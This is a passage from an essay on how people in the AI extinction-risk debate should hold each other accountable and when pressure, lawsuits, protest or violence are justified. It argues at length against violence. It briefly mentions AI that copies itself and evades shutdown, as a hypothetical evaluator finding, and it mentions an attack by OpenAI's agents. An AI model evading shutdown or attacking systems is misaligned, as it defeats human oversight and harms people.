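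Reciprocal scoring, one proposed way around this, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. It worked well in a study of the effects of Covid policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters with little evidence could score well by staying close to the last published median, which would reward groupthink.

The two sides therefore have to judge each other on nearer events. General accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no relation to people's fear of extinction, so doomers and critics need events that they themselves have said would change their minds. The 2023 project collected such statements. Its median sceptic, for example, would become much more worried if independent evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, while its median concerned participant would become much less worried if certain safety researchers became much less worried themselves.

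Statements like these are a kind of commitment. If the evaluators report such abilities and a sceptic doesn't change their view, the sceptic should publicly explain why, and so should a doomer who ignores the researchers' change of mind. The explanation might be good, because people can learn other things in the meantime or discover that they misjudged what would persuade them. Anyone can ask for it without waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe.

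### Getting things corrected

People are also accountable for how they describe their opponents, and even careful writers often make small errors. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's words correctly, including "within the next decade", but then restates them as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. This shortens his forecast by about six years, an error that Shendruk, as a critic of sloppy numbers, has good reason to correct.

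Newspapers made a more consequential mistake about *AI 2027*. Its authors had named 2027 as the most likely year for their scenario, but the most likely year can be earlier than the median, the year by which the scenario has even odds of happening. If you give 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, your median may be 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026) complains that The Guardian, The Independent and others compared the old most likely year with a newer median. The forecast had moved later, but this comparison exaggerated the change. (Pinker was more careful here and mentioned that the authors' medians were later than 2027.) The authors wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

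They had more control over their own website. They added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword about how uncertain they were. They also changed which author's forecast visitors saw first, because reporters had mistaken Eli Lifland's figures for Kokotajlo's. They had explained on the old page whose figures these were, but it makes sense to fix a page that people keep misreading, even if you weren't strictly at fault.

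The same applies to what people share. Somebody who passes on a false quotation from Yudkowsky or LeCun to 100,000 followers should post the correction to all of them, not in a reply that few will see. Deleting the post without comment stops it spreading but leaves people who have already read it misinformed.

An error bounty pays people for finding mistakes. AI Futures Project's *About Us* offers $100 for an error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model behind the scenario's dates. The authors paid $500, agreed that a graph they had tweeted didn't represent the model properly, and withdrew one of their arguments for ever faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* still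 rejected most of the criticism. But in July Lifland moved his even-odds date for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

The offer has obvious weaknesses. The authors decide what counts as an error, and $500 is poor pay for the hours titotal must have spent. But most participants offer nothing, so it's still much better than the norm. A critic who sells books or lectures on why the doomers are wrong could cheaply make the same offer.

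When someone refuses to correct a plain mistake, opponents usually try to embarrass them. This sometimes works, especially on institutions that want people to trust them, but there are reasons to use it sparingly. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that people tend to think more self-critically if they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they said, so public demands for an apology mostly produce a defence instead.

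Crowds can also create sympathy for their target. In experiments published in 2018, Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed people offensive social media posts. Participants found a single angry reply admirable, but when many people had piled on, they saw the same reply more as bullying and felt sorrier for the offender.

Shaming also falls hardest on people who keep good records. Kokotajlo has published a date for almost every year since 2018, so anyone who wants to mock him has plenty of material. Pundits who never give dates avoid this. If forecasters are ridiculed every time they admit an error, the sensible ones will stop giving dates.

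## When may campaigners use pressure instead of argument?

Campaigners may use pressure to get a hearing from people who won't listen, or to bring a question before a court or parliament that has to hear both sides. Pressure is much harder to justify when it makes people give in without persuading them. Violence against people who work on AI is wrong even if you believe their work will probably kill everyone. Pressure means any way of changing what people say or do other than giving them reasons to believe a claim. It includes money, shame, lawsuits, disruption and threats, and people on every side of the AI dispute have used some of these since 2025.

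### Weapons that work for anyone

Scott Alexander made the case for sticking to argument in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was responding to writers who had lost faith in facts after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election and wanted better stories and more emotional appeals. Alexander objected that these methods work for anybody. A health institute can make a moving film about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, viewers will probably find the films equally convincing, whatever the facts are. He called such methods symmetric weapons. Violence is another, because bad people can use it as effectively as good people.

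Reasoned argument is an asymmetric weapon, one that is stronger in the hands of people who are right. They can find better evidence and more experts, at least when everyone involved is intelligent and charitable. Alexander thought that a side using only symmetric weapons should expect to win about half the time, by luck. Even if good people win more fights because they have more friends, he said, they first had to gain those friends by some other means, mostly persuasion.

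He didn't discuss money or ridicule, but both seem symmetric. A donor can pay to spread a false claim as easily as a true one, and people laugh at accurate warnings as well as silly ones. Some kinds of pressure are less symmetric. It is easier to give up a fortune for a cause you believe in than for one you don't, so such sacrifices favour sincere campaigners, though not necessarily those who are right.

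Alexander admitted that the ideal conditions for argument may never occur. He thought people should use symmetric weapons, if only because the other side will, and said he would shoot Stalin if he met him and had a gun. He warned only that symmetric weapons aren't a long-term solution.

In Jürgen Habermas's terms, pressure is strategic action, because it works on people's hopes and fears instead of getting them to agree that a goal is reasonable. Tufts University's introduction to Habermas gives threats and payments as examples. Managers who delay a model because of a worrying test report will probably keep it back until somebody fixes the problem, whereas managers who delay it because protesters are blocking the car park have no reason to wait once the protesters go home.

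Habermas thought some strategic action was acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that large societies need markets and bureaucracies, which coordinate people largely through money and power, within legal limits. He worried that money and power would take over parts of life that depend on people reaching an understanding, as when market strategies govern universities. An argument about whether AI could kill everyone seems like one that money and power shouldn't decide.

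### When the other side won't negotiate

Martin Luther King wrote his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in April 1963 to eight white clergymen who had called his demonstrations unwise and recommended negotiation. King agreed that negotiation was the aim, but Birmingham's leaders had refused to negotiate in good faith, and its merchants had promised to take down humiliating racial signs and then left most of them up. He described four steps: finding out the facts, negotiating, preparing to accept blows and jail without hitting back, and only then direct action. Direct action was meant to create a situation "so crisis-packed that it will inevitably open the door to negotiation".

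King's marches and boycotts were meant to pressure opponents into negotiations, where they would have to give reasons. He also said that someone who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and accept the penalty, which makes civil disobedience harder to use for a cause you don't believe in.

John Rawls set stricter conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. It appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Rawls thought it justified in a nearly just society when people are protesting against a serious and clear injustice, they have tried the normal political appeals in good faith and failed, and too few groups are doing this at once to undermine respect for the law.

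Doomers have trouble meeting the first condition. Rawls had in mind wrongs that anyone can see, such as denying a minority the vote, and he was wary of civil disobedience over questions that depend on complicated facts. How likely AI is to kill everyone is such a question. A doomer could answer that the injustice is clear even if the probability isn't, because a few companies are imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. This is a good answer if the risk is substantial, but critics deny that it is. Critics can more easily argue that the second condition isn't met, because politicians were discussing AI constantly in autumn 2026, though they had passed little legislation.

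Habermas defended civil disobedience in 1983, when West Germans were protesting against the arrival of American missiles. Like Rawls, he saw it as a symbolic appeal to the majority. On that view, a brief, peaceful sit-in outside a laboratory may be part of a public argument, unlike a blockade meant to make research impossible.

Campaigners also have a practical reason to use pressure, since argument does little good if nobody hears it. In 1968 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described protest as a resource for people who have few others. They can't offer officials much, so they try to attract the attention of third parties who can. A group of volunteers can't match an AI company's advertising budget, but it can stand outside the company's office with a banner to attract reporters. This is a reason to let poorer campaigners be noisy, but it doesn't show that they're right, and it doesn't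 apply to a campaign with rich donors.

Disruption can also reduce support for a campaign. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking roads or vandalising property, made people identify less with the protesters and sympathise less with their cause, even though such tactics are good at attracting publicity.

### Letters, resignations and hunger strikes

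In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The statement is too short to contain much argument. Its signatures don't force anyone to do anything, but they are some evidence of what informed people believe. Geoffrey Hinton's is some evidence of what AI researchers think, while Prince Harry's mainly helps the statement get press coverage.

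Resignations can provide better evidence, because people who leave can describe what they saw. They also get attention, as Jacob Coxon's did. But the person who resigns can't control what the public takes from it. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) says that earlier warnings didn't spread, but that by September 2026 AI's mathematical results and the attack by OpenAI's agents had made the public more receptive. Lambert thinks some of the most extreme views of the risk reached a mass audience because fear is the simplest story to spread.

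In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other big companies agreed to stop too. Hassabis could have answered that in a sentence, so the strike was mostly an attempt to get a hearing. A hunger strike leaves little doubt that the striker believes AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. It can also become closer to a threat. Someone who says "I'll die unless you close the laboratory" is asking an executive to act out of guilt, and someone with the opposite demand could use the same tactic.

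### Blockades and lawsuits

Stop AI, a small protest group, has gone further by blocking the doors of OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Police arrested some of its members, who hoped to use their trial to present the danger of AI to a jury. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during an event and handed Sam Altman a subpoena to testify. The blockaders acted openly and were ready to face a court, as King and Rawls would want. But they also stopped employees who disagreed with them from going to work, and those employees hadn't refused to listen to anybody.

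On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, in Claims Journal (November 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. If they won, a court would override the companies' judgement, so the suit is much stronger pressure than a hunger strike. But the court would first have to hear both sides, and the losers could appeal, so someone who thinks the suit is foolish can still accept that a court is a fair place to argue against it.

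The leaders' warnings could be important legal evidence of what executives believe, though not of whether they are right. It would be a pity if the suit led executives to stop voicing their fears.

### Subpoenas, elections and dismissals

Companies can use the courts too. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it. One went to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had supported a Californian AI safety law. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy served him at dinner, and that the subpoena demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Another went to Tyler Johnston's Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics.

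OpenAI had a right to ask about Musk's money if it bore on the case, but it is hard to see why it needed to know what a campaigner had said to legislators about a bill. A company with hundreds of lawyers can easily absorb the cost of such a demand, but a nonprofit with a staff of two or three may have to stop its other work. Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover his organisation. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he might be risking his career by saying so. The demands made criticism more expensive without giving anyone a reason to think the critics were wrong.

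Leading the Future, the campaign group that opposes strict AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

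Election adverts can contain arguments, but a group that wants to influence AI policy needn't mention AI in them. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's group, spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, with adverts that weren't about cryptocurrency. Spending like this warns other politicians what may happen to them if they sponsor a bill the group opposes. A legislator can respond by changing her vote without changing her mind about AI, which makes such spending a very pure case of strategic action. The same is true of money spent to frighten politicians into supporting safety laws. Anthropic may reasonably say that it couldn't leave the spending to its opponents, and that excuse would be acceptable by the standard in Alexander's 2017 essay.

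Employers can also apply pressure by dismissing staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, while they accused it of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. One of the three said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems.

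Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. A company may dismiss people who leak its secrets, including safety researchers. But the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the affair had discouraged open disagreement, and that could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who sees colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an evaluator may tell evaluators less. Much of the evidence about AI risk is inside the companies, so the public loses more from this kind of silence than it would in most industries. To avoid it, OpenAI could publish the rule it says the three broke and explain what staff may still say.

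Monitoring campaigners is a less familiar form of pressure, which Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. After a year of threats against its staff, Anthropic has good reason to look out for dangerous people. But lawful campaigners may become more cautious if they think the company is tracking them, so it should explain whom it watches and why.

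### Should people at AI companies just stop?

Some doomers think that the obvious way to put pressure on AI companies is to stop working for them. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Around the start of November, Alexander attacked the wider idea in *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which attributes three demands to SURA's supporters:

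- AI companies that care about safety must stop, whether or not their rivals do.
- Employees who care about safety should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
- A country that cares about safety should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries carry on.

Alexander prefers what he calls Plan A, a pause that everyone agrees to. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and he wants to be ready for Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about safety stay ahead for as long as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously capable, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. If those companies have already stopped, or their most worried employees have left, Plan C has little chance of working.

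The strength of this argument depends on how much safer the careful companies are. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if everyone pauses, 20 per cent if a careful company wins the race and 30 per cent if a careless one does. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a pause and the careful company otherwise wins, the total risk is 18.5 per cent. If the careful company drops out and a careless one would win instead, the total risk falls only if the chance of a pause rises above 46 per cent, which is a lot to expect from one company's example. But if the risk from a careless winner were 22 per cent instead of 30, the chance of a pause would only need to rise to about 21 per cent. People who think the careful companies are hardly any safer than the others therefore have good reason to favour SURA, and those who trust Anthropic have good reason to oppose it.

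The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that safety measures cost money and time, which only companies with a lead can afford. If the leaders paused now, those behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill us all for at least three years. (An AI company called Mechanize sponsored the post, as he disclosed.)

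Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, says in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander chose too easy a target. Irving proposes that one company stop its research on more capable AI and see whether others follow. If they don't, it starts training again. Its staff work on safety and products in the meantime, so nobody has to be fired. The company would lose much less than by dropping out for good, because a failed attempt would use up only part of its lead. Irving also questions whether it is easier to get a company to promise that it will pause if others do. Its managers would then have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

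Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, grants Alexander's point that Plan A may well fail. But he thinks people should need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. He also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they seem, since a reasonable amount of quitting and warning could help Plan C as well as Plan A. One researcher who leaves and speaks out may do a lot to inform the public but little to slow the company. Ten thousand leaving at once would be more like a strike, forcing the company to slow down whether or not its managers had changed their minds.

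Alexander worries partly about awareness itself, since an alarmed public might demand the wrong things. Katja Grace, who ran the AI Impacts surveys, disagrees with people who treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god". In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that involving the public isn't very dangerous, and that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. Her second point assumes that the danger from AI is large, so it won't persuade a critic. But the critic can accept the first, because people who will bear a risk have a claim to hear about it.

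### Buterin and the beautiful weapons

On 28 November, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sided with SURA against Scott Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He spends more effort attacking Plan C than defending each of SURA's demands. He says Plan C amounts to much the same thing as cruder calls for America to win the AI race, which hold that we are the good people and so should get the dangerous thing first. He then quotes Alexander's 2017 essay against him, arguing that speed is a symmetric weapon because a company doesn't have to be right about ethics to train a model quickly. Buterin wants people to follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and a rule that lets every company that trusts itself race would let nearly every company race.

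Buterin would rather spread power out. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight among his alternatives. Many doomers would worry that open access to models also helps people who want to misuse them.

Alexander could fairly have replied by citing the old essay, which allows people to use symmetric weapons when their opponents will. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply he posted on X, in which he stressed that his first choice was a mutual pause and his second was a pause among the safest companies. If bargaining fails, he doesn't think the next step is to press the better side to surrender. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He wants everyone to give up nuclear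 weapons, but he wouldn't ask one country to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

Ben Pace answered with analogies of his own. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would end all human life. One country is secretly stockpiling them to blackmail the world, and a second starts doing the same so it can seize power first and stop the other. Pace asks whether you would reward the second country or punish it too.

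These comparisons differ in whether the better side could harm everyone else by winning. Nobody expects Ukraine to destroy the world by winning, but a careful company that builds superintelligence might. The race is more like Alexander's war if careful companies can probably control superintelligence, and more like Pace's if they probably can't. So the dispute over pressure depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, which is a factual question that we can't settle with either set of analogies.

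Buterin's objection has one advantage regardless of that answer. Alexander excused symmetric weapons as a temporary measure, to use while people slowly get better at telling truth from falsehood. Under Plan C, one company would make a choice that may be permanent, so a better argument might come too late to correct it.

### Attacks on people and property

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat linked to a former member of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence. It expelled him and warned the police and the big AI companies.

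On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's house. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. Five days later, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt and police made no arrest. That September, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

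We can't infer much about doomers from these events. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were investigating whether the Texas man had help, and in July a court heard new details about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco). People also oppose AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), experts say that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. If they are right, an executive who tells people that AI will take their jobs and that they can't stop it may add to the danger as much as a doomer does.

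Campaigners who say that millions could die should expect a few listeners to conclude that violence is justified. They can keep saying what they believe, but they should clearly reject violence and report anyone who seems to be planning it, as Stop AI did. PauseAI, which organises demonstrations in several countries, tells its volunteers to keep them peaceful and legal.

### Does a high P(doom) justify violence?

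Some critics say that doomers can't believe what they say, because if they did they would be attacking data centres. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent expects 1.6 billion deaths on average, out of about eight billion people. The critics argue that one executive's death would hardly count by comparison.

The sum leaves out how much the attack would change the risk. Killing an executive wouldn't remove the 20 per cent risk, because the company would appoint another and its rivals at home and abroad would carry on. The attack could easily raise the risk, for example by turning the public against safety laws. An increase of only a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of extinction would mean eight million more deaths on average. So the more people you think AI may kill, the more careful you should be about tactics that might backfire.

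Peaceful campaigns often succeed more than violent ones. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Most of these campaigns sought to remove a government or foreign occupier, a much larger aim than passing an AI law, and the violent movements may have faced harsher regimes to begin with. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of the American civil rights era offers a closer comparison. It found that peaceful protests tended to increase support for the Democrats in nearby counties, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 election.

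Violence also damages the public debate about AI risk. Ellis and colleagues report that executives have been reconsidering how they talk about their products. Frank statements from executives are some of the best evidence outsiders have, and threats make such statements less likely. Many employees of AI companies share the doomers' fears and would find it harder to say so if people associated those fears with firebombs.

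A purely practical objection may seem too weak, because it suggests that murder would be fine if it worked. Most people think that others have a right not to be killed, even when killing them would do more good than harm. A determined doomer could reply that this right isn't absolute, since you may kill someone who is trying to kill you, and that an executive who gambles with eight billion lives isn't an innocent bystander. But killing in self-defence is normally justified only if the threat is imminent and nothing less would stop it. An executive asleep at home isn't about to kill anyone, and campaigners can still vote, sue, publish and march. A firebomb also endangers other people in the house, who haven't gambled with anyone's life.

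The rights argument gets weaker as the danger gets closer and other remedies fail, but people can misjudge whether this has happened. If 1,000 worried people each independently have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that violence has become necessary, the chance that at least one of them will do so is above 99.99 per cent. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits. They advise people in this position to give weight to the judgement of the others. Almost everyone who fears AI rejects violence, so a lone dissenter should suspect that he is mistaken.

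People who think doomers are the danger could use the same reasoning. Somebody convinced that AI will cure cancer could estimate, with just as much confidence, that a five-year pause would kill tens of millions of patients, and decide to attack the campaigners who want one. A doomer who doesn't accept this reasoning from his opponents can't use it himself.

### Private violence and state force

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the doomer most often accused of advocating violence. In a March 2023 article for Time, he called for an international agreement to stop the training of powerful AI systems and said that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics have sometimes shortened this to a call for bombing data centres, which leaves out the agreement and the role of governments. That is unfair, because every law ultimately depends on force, and wanting states to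 enforce a law is different from encouraging individuals to commit violence.

A large part of the difference is that a government enforcing a treaty acts openly. It has told people beforehand what the rule is and given them a chance to obey it. Other states can inspect the evidence, and voters or courts can punish officials who get it wrong. An attacker who acts alone makes the rule, judges the case and carries out the sentence, and nobody has a chance to answer him. Support for a treaty has also spread beyond Yudkowsky's circle. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* reports that by September 2026 industry insiders were demanding enforceable treaties and a global licensing system for superintelligence.

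Critics are still entitled to say that an airstrike is violence and that it could start a war. Yudkowsky accepted in the same article that governments might have to risk war, and anyone who proposes his treaty ought to count that risk among its possible harms. The harm might be very large if the country with the data centre has nuclear weapons.

It also matters whether that country signed the treaty. A state that joins a treaty agrees to its penalties, but Yudkowsky's proposal would also apply to countries outside the agreement. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel said would produce weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, even though few governments wanted Saddam Hussein to have a bomb. A strike on a country that had not agreed to stop training AI would face the same objection unless the Security Council had authorised it first, and any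 permanent member, including the United States and China, could veto the authorisation.
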